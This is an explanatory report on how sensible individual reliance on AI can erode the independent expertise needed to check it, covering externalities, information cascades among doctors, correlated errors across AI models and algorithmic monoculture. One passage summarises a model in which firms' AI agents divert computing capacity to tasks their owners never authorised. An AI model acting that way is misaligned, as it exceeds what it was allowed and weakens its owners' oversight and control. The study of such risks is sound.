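# Individually rational reliance on AI and the loss of the expertise needed to check it

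## How can sensible reliance on AI leave everyone worse off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on diagnoses, legal questions, investments and computer code. Following the advice is sensible for many of these people because it saves effort and often gives them a better answer than they would have reached alone. Economists call such a choice individually rational, meaning that no other available option would serve the person better. They have recently studied what happens when nearly everyone makes this choice. Somebody still has to be able to tell when the AI is wrong, and that ability depends on people who investigate for themselves, stay in practice and teach newcomers. As AI improves, each person may have less reason to do these things.

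The private return to an action is what the person who takes it gains or loses, and the social return adds what everyone else gains or loses. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) illustrates the difference with corporate research. A firm earns money on the products its research produces, but its findings also help other people make discoveries, and the firm typically isn't paid for that. So it does less research than would be best for society. The unpaid benefit is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a person's choice that falls on others and that the person has no reason to take into account. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a harmful externality.

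Public goods produce extreme externalities. They are non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a man who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour from seeing by it. It also counts scientific ideas as public goods, unless a patent protects them. The discovery that a certain AI tool makes a certain mistake is an idea of this kind. Helbling warns that a public good "may not be supplied at all" if supplying it costs a lot and brings the supplier little.

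### A thousand clinics

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand clinics use the same AI diagnostic tool, which has a hidden fault. A clinic can check the tool by having its doctors work through a batch of cases without it. The check costs the clinic 10 and saves it 5 on average, because the doctors catch some wrong answers about their own patients. It also has a 1% chance of exposing the fault, which would let the other clinics correct for it and save about 20 each, or 20,000 in total.

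No clinic checks, even though none is lazy or misinformed, because each would pay 10 to get back 5, whatever the other clinics do. Yet the first check would have returned 205 to the clinics as a group (5 for the clinic that checks, plus 1% of 20,000) for an outlay of 10.

A planner who cared about all the clinics equally would order about 368 checks. Each check helps the other clinics only if every earlier one missed the fault. The chance that the first k − 1 checks all missed it is 0.99^(k−1), so the k-th check is worth 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99^(k−1) to the other clinics. That is 200 for the first check and about 74 for the hundredth. By about the 368th it has fallen to 5, which is the part of the cost that the checking clinic does not get back, so further checks would not be worth their cost.

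| Clinics that check | Chance of finding the fault | Expected saving to the others | Net cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 368 | 97.5% | 19,505 | 1,840 | 17,665 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 19,999 | 5,000 | 14,999 |

The market supplies no independent checks. Society would be better off with some, but the best number would require far fewer than all users to check, because the last 632 checks would cost 3,160 and add less than 500 in savings.

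"Worse off" here means worse off than the clinics could have been. If they had split the planner's bill evenly, each would be nearly 18 better off than it is now. They may all still be better off with the faulty tool than they were before they had it, and the example is no reason to give it up.

Philosophers and economists call this the free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some people contribute and others benefit without contributing from cases where nobody contributes, so there is no benefit to share. The clinics are in the second situation, which David Hume described in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot, since each "would lay the whole burden on others". Hume's neighbours could at least see that an undrained meadow was wet, whereas a clinic can take the lack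 of complaints from 999 others using the tool as evidence that it works. This is how herding starts, in which many people make the same choice because they infer something from one another or from a common source.

Clinics skip the check in this example because it costs 10 and saves the clinic that runs it only 5. If it saved that clinic 12, all thousand would check unprompted, and the others would still benefit. An externality therefore leads to too little checking only when the private return is also less than the cost. Checking seems to be worth the cost for some real hospitals and not for others. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that 61% of American hospitals evaluated their predictive AI models for accuracy in 2023 and 44% for bias, and that hospitals relying on outside developers were less likely to evaluate. HIT Consultant, a health-technology news site, gives 82% and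 74% for 2024. These figures are well above zero, but they don't show how thoroughly each hospital checked or whether any other hospital learned the result.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) generalizes the clinics' problem. Each firm that deploys AI chooses how much effort to spend on verifying it, and the firms' combined effort makes verification easier for all of them through shared tools and safety knowledge. A firm increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals the firm's own share of the harm that the extra effort would prevent. A planner would weigh that cost against the whole harm. Because each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, firms verify too little whenever their share is below one, and their effort falls toward zero as the share does. For the first check in the clinic example, the corresponding share is 5 in 205, or about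 2%.

More checking can also fail to help. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to tasks the owners never authorised, which raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. Owners treat that risk as given, which creates an externality. But when all of them verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert capacity. In this model, extra spending on verification alone does not necessarily raise welfare, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can.

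### What makes a check independent

The planner's formula assumes that each check has a separate chance of finding the fault. To see how much depends on this assumption, we can treat the tool's answer as a signal, meaning evidence that is right more often than chance but can be wrong. Bayesian updating is the rule for how much a signal should change a belief. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same complaint, 100 have a disease. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Before seeing the tool's answer, a doctor should put the chance of disease at 10%. Since 90 of the 270 flagged patients have the disease, a flag should raise that estimate to one in three.

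The doctor then examines the 270 flagged patients with a second method that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the tool's. It flags 81 of the 90 ill patients and 36 of the 180 healthy ones, so 81 of the 117 patients flagged by both methods, or 69%, have the disease. If the doctor instead reruns the same tool and it repeats its answers, it flags the same 270 patients, and each one's chance of having the disease is still one in three, however convincing the agreement looks.

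Precision, the inverse of variance, measures the quality of an estimate of a quantity such as a dose. Higher precision means smaller expected error. When independent estimates are properly combined, their precisions add, so two equally good estimates together have twice the precision of one. Combining estimates with shared errors improves precision much less.

An independent check of an AI's answer is a judgement that does not rely on that AI or on anything that shares its errors. Even a rival company's model may share many of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their predictions gives only about 1.2 times the precision of using one, compared with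 1.9 to 2.5 times for three equally accurate human forecasters.

GPT-4o is an old model, but better models may not fix this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Someone who knew Colombian law could have picked out many of the right answers that the vote missed.

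Some AI output is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues point to mathematical proofs, which people can confirm are correct without knowing how the machine found them. The clinics' difficulty arises in fields that have no such easy test. People can also use AI and still check its work. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) lets each user solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify its answer. It defines collective overreliance as a drift from verifying to accepting.

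### Being right and being believed

The saving of 20,000 also depends on the other clinics hearing of the fault, believing the report and acting on it. This is why the report uses the term "verifiable expertise", which means the ability to make independent checks, held by people who can show others that they have it. A doctor who spots the fault but cannot show that they are competent to judge it helps only the patients in that clinic. People also won't pay for skill they cannot recognise. Catalini and colleagues argue that when buyers cannot tell carefully verified AI work from reckless work, cheap unverified work drives out the verified work.

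Credentials and published methods do help findings spread from one hospital to another. Epic, which had 42% of the American acute-care records market in 2024, supplies its customers with models that predict sepsis, readmission and other outcomes. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside studies from 34 sites and found average accuracy consistently below the company's own figures. The sepsis model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had since held up in independent validation at four health systems. Researchers benefit privately from such work by publishing it, which the clinic example leaves out.

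People who make smaller discoveries also need somewhere to report them. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026).

A check can also find errors and have little effect on the decision. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's notes. Evaluators had noticed errors in the notes from most of the systems that were later approved. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification. *If AI scribes were the test run*, an article by doctors in Healthy Debate, describes the purchasing agency's reliance on vendors' self-reported information as the most significant finding.

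### What may run short

Independent expertise includes new findings, the practised skill of today's experts, and the training of their successors. A society can run short of any one of these without running short of the others.

The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. The engineer benefits from fixing it, but writing it up on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, mostly benefits other people. In the paper's model, general knowledge can fall to zero in the long run, a state called knowledge collapse.

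In the clinic example, the 1% chance that a check exposes the fault depends on the doctors' skill. If the doctors get rusty and that chance falls to one in a thousand, with the other numbers unchanged, the planner wants every clinic to check, and even then the fault stays hidden more than a third of the time. If the chance falls below one in 4,000, the planner would order no checks at all. Money can buy more checks next month, but they will achieve little if nobody can still do them well.

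A shortage of successors takes the longest to show, because people who are already trained keep working. In October 2026 Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that in his old job he would now use AI tools instead of staff economists for much of the daily analysis. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected the replies. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's own staff had gone on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found a budget research centre. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the health department, had instead seen two federal offices need more economists after he built AI tools there, because demand for the work grew. These are recollections from a few offices and can't establish what is true of the whole profession.

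Private incentives probably differ for skill, training and findings. An engineering degree is a private good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on public goods, while everyone gains from living among educated people. Skill and training earn wages, but a bug report posted for strangers usually earns nothing, so one would expect a gap in findings first.

### Costs to oneself and costs to others

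A doctor who relies on an AI tool for five years may discover that she can no longer diagnose without it. Insofar as she bears the loss herself, in pay or in options, it is not an externality, because she has every reason to count it, even though she may still choose badly. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) makes the same distinction. A person counts what her skill will be worth to her later, while a planner also counts its value to everyone else, such as its use in scrutinising AI output and training the next generation. The externality is the difference between the two valuations.

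The remedy depends on why the doctor skips practice. Suppose a year of practice costs her 8 and will be worth 10 to her, but she guesses 6. She skips it by mistake, and a good warning would correct her guess. Now suppose it really is worth 6 to her and another 5 to other people. She has judged its value to her correctly and still skips it, so a warning won't change her mind, but a subsidy equal to the benefit to others would.

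The clinic example leaves open what the doctors did before the tool came, which determines whether their reliance on it harms other clinics. If they worked through every case themselves, and some of what they noticed reached other clinics, then the tool has removed a benefit those clinics used to get for free. But if their unaided work mostly repeated what everyone already knew, as long division by hand does, nobody else loses anything when they stop. The evidence therefore has to show whether reliance on AI only saves the individual effort or also destroys something others need. A fall in human effort is compatible with both, so one has to check whether the other clinics' decisions got worse.

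## Why do rational people copy others instead of finding out for themselves?

Copying is usually a sensible way to learn. Someone who knows nothing about two restaurants has good reason to pick the fuller one, because the people inside may know something. Two papers from 1992 showed that when everyone reasons like this, a population can make the wrong choice even though its members together have more than enough evidence to make the right one.

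Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined a hundred people choosing between restaurants A and B. Common opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private signal about which is better, and these signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that signal from the first person's choice. It cancels out her own, so she follows common opinion and chooses A too. She would have done so whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All hundred end up in A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

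### How a cascade forms

Banerjee's diners were unlucky in who arrived first. The simplest model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lets us calculate how often such bad luck occurs. Suppose a hundred doctors must each choose between a tablet and an injection for the same condition. At first, each treatment is equally likely to be the better one. Every doctor has a private signal, such as how a few of their own patients did, which points to the better treatment 70% of the time. The doctors choose one after another, and each sees what earlier colleagues chose but not why.

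Ana chooses first and follows her signal. Ben can infer her signal from her choice. If his own agrees with it, he chooses the same treatment. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose the tablet is in fact better. Their choices can then turn out in three ways:

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both tablet | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 59.5% |
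| Both injection | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 19.5% |
| One of each | the remainder | 21% |

If Ana and Ben chose differently, Cara, who comes third, knows that their signals were opposed. The two signals cancel out, so she follows her own, as Ana did.

If they both chose the tablet, Cara will prescribe it too, even if her own signal favours the injection. Two tablet choices are about three times as likely when the tablet is better as when the injection is (59.5% against 19.5%), while her signal favours the injection by only 7 to 3. Combining the two gives a 57% chance that the tablet is better. Dev, who comes fourth, knows that Cara would have prescribed the tablet whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is the hundredth doctor. In an information cascade like this one, people choosing in sequence rationally ignore their own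 evidence, so their choices reveal nothing new.

A cascade begins with Cara 79% of the time, and the chance that none has begun after ten choices is 0.04%. Each pair of doctors who choose before a cascade has begun has a 59.5% chance of starting a correct one and a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong one, so the herd settles on the better treatment about 75% of the time and on the worse one about 25%. If each signal is right with probability p, the chance of a correct herd is p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. A doctor who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so copying adds about five percentage points. If the doctors had instead pooled their hundred signals and gone with the majority, they would have chosen wrongly less than once in 60,000 tries.

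The exact figures depend on Ben tossing a coin when he is undecided. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field published in its final form in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024, assumes instead that undecided people follow their own signal. Ben's choice then always reveals his signal, and the herd is right 84% of the time. This is better than with the coin toss, but still only as accurate as two signals that agree, even though there are a hundred signals in all.

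### What the group loses

When the cascade starts with Cara, 98 doctors' signals never affect anything. Part of the information in Ben's signal is also lost, because nobody else knows whether he chose by tossing a coin.

Cara has no reason to prevent this. If her signal favours the injection and she acts on it, she is right 43% of the time instead of 57%. The benefit would go to the 97 doctors after her, who could learn something from her choice if they knew she was following her own signal. Banerjee called this a "herd externality". The model leaves out the possibility that Cara tells her colleagues what she had seen. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch focus on choices partly because they may be more credible than words. Real doctors talk to one another, but Cara gains nothing by doing so, and a little effort or embarrassment might keep her quiet.

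Banerjee found that the group can do better if the first few people cannot see one another's choices. Suppose the first 21 doctors choose alone. Each is right 70% of the time and the majority is right 97% of the time, so every later doctor can do at least that well. On average, about 92 of the hundred doctors choose the better treatment, compared with 75 in the ordinary sequence. Each early doctor's chance of being right falls by at most about five percentage points, while the later doctors' chances rise by more than twenty.

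Keeping people apart does not always help, though. In *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied who should see whose choices if the last person is to choose well. Isolating the early choosers works best when everyone's evidence is of similar quality. But if some people have conclusive evidence, it can be better to let everyone see everything. A doctor who sees a long run of identical choices and still chooses differently shows her colleagues that she must know something unusual. They couldn't infer this if she hadn't seen the earlier choices. The paper found that the best number of isolated choosers falls as conclusive evidence becomes more common.

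### When herds go right

Herding, which *Social learning equilibria* (2012) treats as a weak form of agreement, can lead people to the right answer. With two options and two possible truths, whether it does depends on how strong one person's signal can be. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far any of them can sway someone undecided. The doctors' signals are bounded because none can make an undecided doctor more than 70% sure. Signals are unbounded if there is always some chance, however small, of one strong enough to overturn any belief short of certainty. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that a herd is certain to settle on the right option eventually if signals are unbounded, but can stay wrong for ever if they are bounded.

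The reason is easiest to see with log odds, which add when someone combines independent pieces of evidence. One doctor's signal is worth 0.85 in log odds (the logarithm of 7/3), in either direction. Two tablet choices are worth 1.12, which is more than one doctor's signal. Once the crowd's total exceeds the strongest signal anyone can have, nobody's signal can change their choice and the total stops growing. If there is no strongest signal, somebody will eventually have one strong enough to break a wrong herd. The 2021 survey uses this argument to show that, when signals are bounded, the choices of a crowd of any size contain no more evidence than two of the strongest private signals.

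This result offers limited reassurance. We cannot tell from data whether extremely strong signals are very rare or don't exist at all, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in an earlier draft of their survey. Even when such signals exist, learning can take a very long time. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) calls learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices in an endless sequence of people is finite. That number is infinite for many kinds of unbounded signal, including the simple case where a person's private belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

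Brandl and colleagues then asked what a benevolent planner could do about it. The planner decides what each person learns about earlier choices and can subsidize either option. Precise information helps the person who receives it, but she then relies on it, so her choice reveals little about her own signal. If the information is vaguer, her choice reveals more, but she errs more often. For a broad class of signals, if learning is already inefficient, no disclosure rule can make it efficient, even with subsidies from a finite budget. Efficient learning would require the planner to reward people for going against the consensus, and to keep raising the reward as the consensus strengthens. Hardly anyone collects the reward, so actual spending can be tiny, but the offer has to be credible. Brandl and colleagues identify incentives as the obstacle because a planner who could tell people how to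 use their signals would succeed.

When there are more than two possible truths, people's initial beliefs also matter. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with three possible truths. With the same signals and preferences, people starting from some beliefs end up choosing the right action, while people starting from others may herd on the wrong one.

Finer choices can also prevent cascades. If each doctor chose a dose instead of a treatment, colleagues could infer her signal from the dose, because slightly different signals would produce slightly different doses. Banerjee noted that choices are often too coarse for this, since machines, for example, come in only a few sizes. But adding just one option may make matters worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are right 70% of the time, and each person's loss is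 the square of the distance between her choice and the truth. If the only choices are 0 and 1, the first person follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If she can also choose ½, she does, because her loss is then only 0.25. She would pick ½ whatever her signal, so her choice reveals nothing, and everyone after her does the same.

Seeing how earlier choices turned out helps herds correct themselves, but people see results only for the options that somebody has tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which option a pays either 1 or −1, option b pays either 2 or −2, and everybody sees every result. If the early signals favour a and it pays 1, people may stay with it for ever and never discover that b would have paid 2. Wrong cascades can also form and last when people know some of the reasons behind earlier choices, even if each person sees the signal of the person immediately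 before them.

### Why new public evidence can break a herd

In the doctors' case, a large herd is hardly stronger evidence than the first two choices alone, although it looks stronger. The odds in favour of the tablet are about 3 to 1 whether three doctors have chosen it or three thousand. If someone then published a study favouring the injection that was only as reliable as one doctor's signal, the odds would fall to about 1.3 to 1, and the next doctor would return to using her own signal.

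Occasional public evidence can therefore help a lot. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They mention a village in New Mexico as a possible real case. The share of its 84 maize growers who planted a new hybrid rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse.

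But public information can make the group less accurate if it arrives before anyone has chosen. Suppose that before Ana chooses, all hundred doctors see a public signal that is right 71% of the time. It is slightly better than anyone's private signal, so Ana follows it whatever her own signal is, and so does everyone else. The group is now right 71% of the time instead of 75%. An AI answer that everyone sees first could have the same effect. Once a cascade has started, public evidence can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal any private information that it could displace.

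### When signals cost money

So far everyone has received a signal without having to pay or work for it. The doctors in a cascade ignored their signals, but a researcher could still have asked all hundred doctors afterwards and found the answer. If getting a signal takes money or effort, doctors who expect to ignore it won't get one, so the researcher will have no signals to collect from them.

Suppose choosing the better treatment is worth 100 to each doctor and a signal costs 1. Ana buys one because it raises her chance of being right from 50% to 70%. Ben sees her choice and can be right 70% of the time by copying it. Buying his own signal would gain him nothing, even if it were free. If it agreed with Ana's choice, he would do what he would have done anyway, and if it disagreed, the two treatments would be equally likely to be better, so switching wouldn't help. Cara knows that Ben bought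 nothing, so she is in the same position, and all hundred doctors end up relying on Ana's one signal. Yet if the next 20 doctors also bought signals and followed them, the remaining 79 could be right 97% of the time instead of 70%. That would be worth about 2,160 to them, at an extra cost of 20. Each doctor is right to save the money, but the group is much worse off, as with the clinics that skip checking their diagnostic tool.

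Ben's signal is worth nothing because it is exactly as good as Ana's. Roberto Burguet and Xavier Vives (2000) instead let people choose how much precision to buy. In a simple version of their model, everyone wants to estimate the same quantity, such as the best dose, and loses the square of their error. If an estimate has precision ρ, the expected loss is 1/ρ, so a small increase in precision reduces the loss by 1/ρ² per unit. If a unit costs c, buying more stops being worthwhile once ρ reaches 1/√c. The first person buys that much, and everyone who can infer the estimate from that person's choice buys nothing. A planner who counted the savings of all N people would keep buying until N/ρ² equalled c, which gives √N times as much precision, or ten times as much for a hundred people.

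Unbounded signals don't solve this problem, because a signal strong enough to break a wrong herd doesn't help if nobody pays to look for it. In Nageeb Ali's *Herding with Costly Information* (2018), people's choices respond to every small change in their beliefs. If signals were free, that would be enough for the group to learn the truth. When signals are costly, the group is sure to learn it only if people who can get them at a cost arbitrarily close to zero keep arriving. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Manuel Mueller-Frank and Mallesh Pai (2016) reached the same conclusion for people who pay to sample the options themselves, and that wrong cascades also remain possible when there is a small charge for asking a predecessor about her reasons. A small charge for seeing what others chose can instead help the group learn, because early choosers then rely on their own signals and later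 ones can learn from them. Making other people's answers cheaper to see may therefore reduce what a group knows.

*Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) describes a case where more copying makes a herd more informative. Each person sees how many of the last few people took a risky option, but not which of them knew whether it was profitable. Imitators make runs of the risky option last longer. Someone who sees a run is then more likely to be seeing part of a long one, and long runs contain more choices by people who knew. Copying can reduce the number of informed people when learning the truth takes money or effort, but not in this model, where each person has a fixed chance of learning it without either.

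### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) ran the first laboratory test of cascade theory. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, and then they took turns guessing aloud which urn it came from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Later experiments, reviewed in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), found that people copy less than is best for them. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined data from many cascade experiments and found that participants followed their own signals too often. A reanalysis with more data in 2013 found a smaller bias, and an experiment published in 2022 found it only when a person's signal conflicted with what others had done. Those are the cases that matter for cascades, because a signal that agrees with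 the herd would not change anyone's choice.

Although this stubbornness is a mistake for the individual, it helps everyone who chooses later. The herd of doctors was right 75% of the time when undecided doctors tossed a coin and 84% of the time when they followed their own signals. If doctors trusted their signals even more, their choices would reveal more of those signals. The standard theory therefore probably overstates how quickly real groups stop learning.

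Agranov and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 606 participants. Groups of eight had 20 rounds to work out whether an urn held six green balls and four red ones or the reverse, and each member saw a new ball every round. People who saw their own balls and everyone's guesses did better than people who saw only their own balls. Even when everyone could see all the balls, seeing the guesses as well improved accuracy, possibly because people could rely on others' arithmetic when the colours were nearly balanced. So copying is clearly useful, but when participants saw guesses without the balls behind them, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When they could see the balls too, the larger groups did better. The extra members had seen extra balls, but the others could not learn what those balls showed from the guesses alone.

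People can also copy too much. Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker (2018) had participants choose four at a time, so that each group of four had seen the same earlier choices. A rational person would allow for this overlap and sometimes choose the opposite of what the last group did. Participants hardly ever did so, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors. Aislinn Bohren (2016) showed that, in the long run, people who overestimate how independent earlier choices were can become certain of the wrong answer, because they take every new follower as fresh evidence. Modest contrary evidence doesn't break such a herd.

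Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker (2004) charged participants a small fee for each signal. In theory only the first person should buy one, but many later participants did too, so the group had more evidence than the theory predicts. Because the fee was small and the task ended within a session, we can't tell from the experiment whether a doctor would keep paying for evidence that usually agrees with what her colleagues already do.

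## What changes when everyone consults the same AI?

The hundred doctors who chose in turn between a tablet and an injection had only their own signals and their colleagues' choices to guide them. Suppose they all also see the same AI's answer before choosing. Each doctor's own signal is still right 70% of the time, and everyone knows how accurate the AI is.

### A better adviser and a worse herd

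Suppose the AI is right 69% of the time and recommends the tablet. Ana chooses first and trusts her own signal slightly more than the AI. If her signal also favours the tablet, she prescribes it. The AI's answer and her choice together then outweigh any signal Ben could have, so a cascade on the AI's answer begins. If her signal favours the injection, she prescribes that instead. Her choice almost exactly cancels the AI's answer, so Ben follows his own signal. If he also chooses the injection, everyone after him does the same. If he chooses the tablet, Cara is in the same position as Ana was.

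The herd settles on the right answer with probability 0.7/(1 − 0.3 × 0.7), or 89%, when the AI is right, and 0.7²/(1 − 0.3 × 0.7), or 62%, when the AI is wrong. Overall, the herd is right about 80% of the time.

If the AI is instead right 75% of the time, it is more reliable than any doctor's own signal, so Ana and all the other doctors follow it.

| AI's accuracy | Herd agrees when the AI is right | Herd corrects the AI when it is wrong | Herd is right overall |
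|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 85% | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The stronger AI has made the group less accurate. Only Ana's chance of being right rises, from 70% to 75%. Ben's falls from 78% to 75%, and most later doctors' chances fall by about five percentage points. Still, none of them should ignore the AI, because a doctor relying on her own signal would be right only 70% of the time. The herd with the weaker AI did better even though it used fewer than two doctors' signals on average. The stronger AI has to be right more than about 80% of the time to make up for losing those signals.

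In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a general rule that if the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private impression, the first person follows it and no private evidence ever enters the public record. If the AI is less accurate, people who choose early can still act on their own evidence, which sometimes corrects the AI and sometimes overturns a correct answer.

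The sudden drop at 70% depends on strong assumptions. One is that every doctor's signal is equally reliable, so no doctor has a reason to contradict an AI that is right 75% of the time. If a few doctors had much stronger evidence, they would sometimes contradict it. The model also assumes that doctors see only choices, not the reasons for them, and that their errors are independent of the AI's.

The AI in this example also gives its answer without a confidence level. Suppose the 75% AI is right 90% of the time on half of its cases and 60% on the other half, and it shows the doctors which half each case belongs to. They follow it at once on the first half. On the second half they also use their own signals, and the herd is right 78% of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, although the AI itself is no more accurate than before.

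Without AI, the herd scored 75% when undecided doctors tossed a coin and 84% when they followed their own signals. The 69% AI improves on the coin-toss score and the 75% AI barely changes it, but with either AI the herd does worse than 84%.

People follow a better adviser less readily than the theory predicts. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true, with help from a more accurate AI. Fully rational participants would have copied the AI at once. The average participant gave the AI's answer less weight than her own impression, but as much weight as the judgements of three to six earlier participants. Most people underweighted the AI, while a minority relied on it enough to start a cascade. In simulations, trusting a weak AI too much did more damage than trusting a strong one too little. Showing different users different AI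 signals kept more private evidence in circulation in these simulations.

### How many opinions are there really?

Different AIs can replace lost human evidence only if they make different mistakes. A simple formula measures how much shared errors matter. Suppose n assessors estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent assessors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent assessors:

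m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Assessors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

A hundred assessors whose errors correlate at 0.3 carry about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because a group whose errors correlate at r cannot be worth more than 1/r independent assessors. The last column uses the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found between the forecasting errors of three AI models. If other models' errors were equally correlated, going from three models to a hundred would add the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent assessor, while adding one equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the models' would add a full one.

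People who consult the same AI also start to share errors. Suppose a hundred doctors each estimate the right dose, with independent errors, and a single AI is as accurate as any one of them. Each doctor averages her own estimate with the AI's, which is the best she can do, and doubles her precision. But the AI's estimate now makes up half of every doctor's estimate. The average of all hundred used to be a hundred times as precise as one doctor's original estimate, and now it is only about four times as precise. Someone who knew the AI's estimate could subtract it and recover the doctors' own, but someone who only counted opinions would see a hundred doctors agreeing unusually closely and be more confident than before.

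A second opinion protects a patient much less when both hospitals tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each hospital misreads 10% of scans. If their errors are independent, both misread the same scan 1% of the time. If they simply accept the answers of the same AI, both misread it 10% of the time. If they use different AIs whose errors correlate at 0.77, the figure is about 8%. For this reason, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes judging a set of models by how often they all fail together.

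It is harder to show that AI errors have already spread to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked at 179 questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the forecasts AI models would have produced, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. The remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to defer to them.

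### When competitors share an algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that the algorithm will fail everywhere at once, as a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

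In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the list. If the second firm used its own recruiter, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. The committee can appoint the top two names on its list, or appoint the first and meet again the next day to rank the others afresh. For many kinds of ranking error, meeting again gives a better second appointment.

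Their theorem requires that the fresh ranking be worth having, as in the committee's case, and that a firm do better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately and so leaves better candidates behind. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will use whatever the other does, even though both would hire better candidates on average if neither used it.

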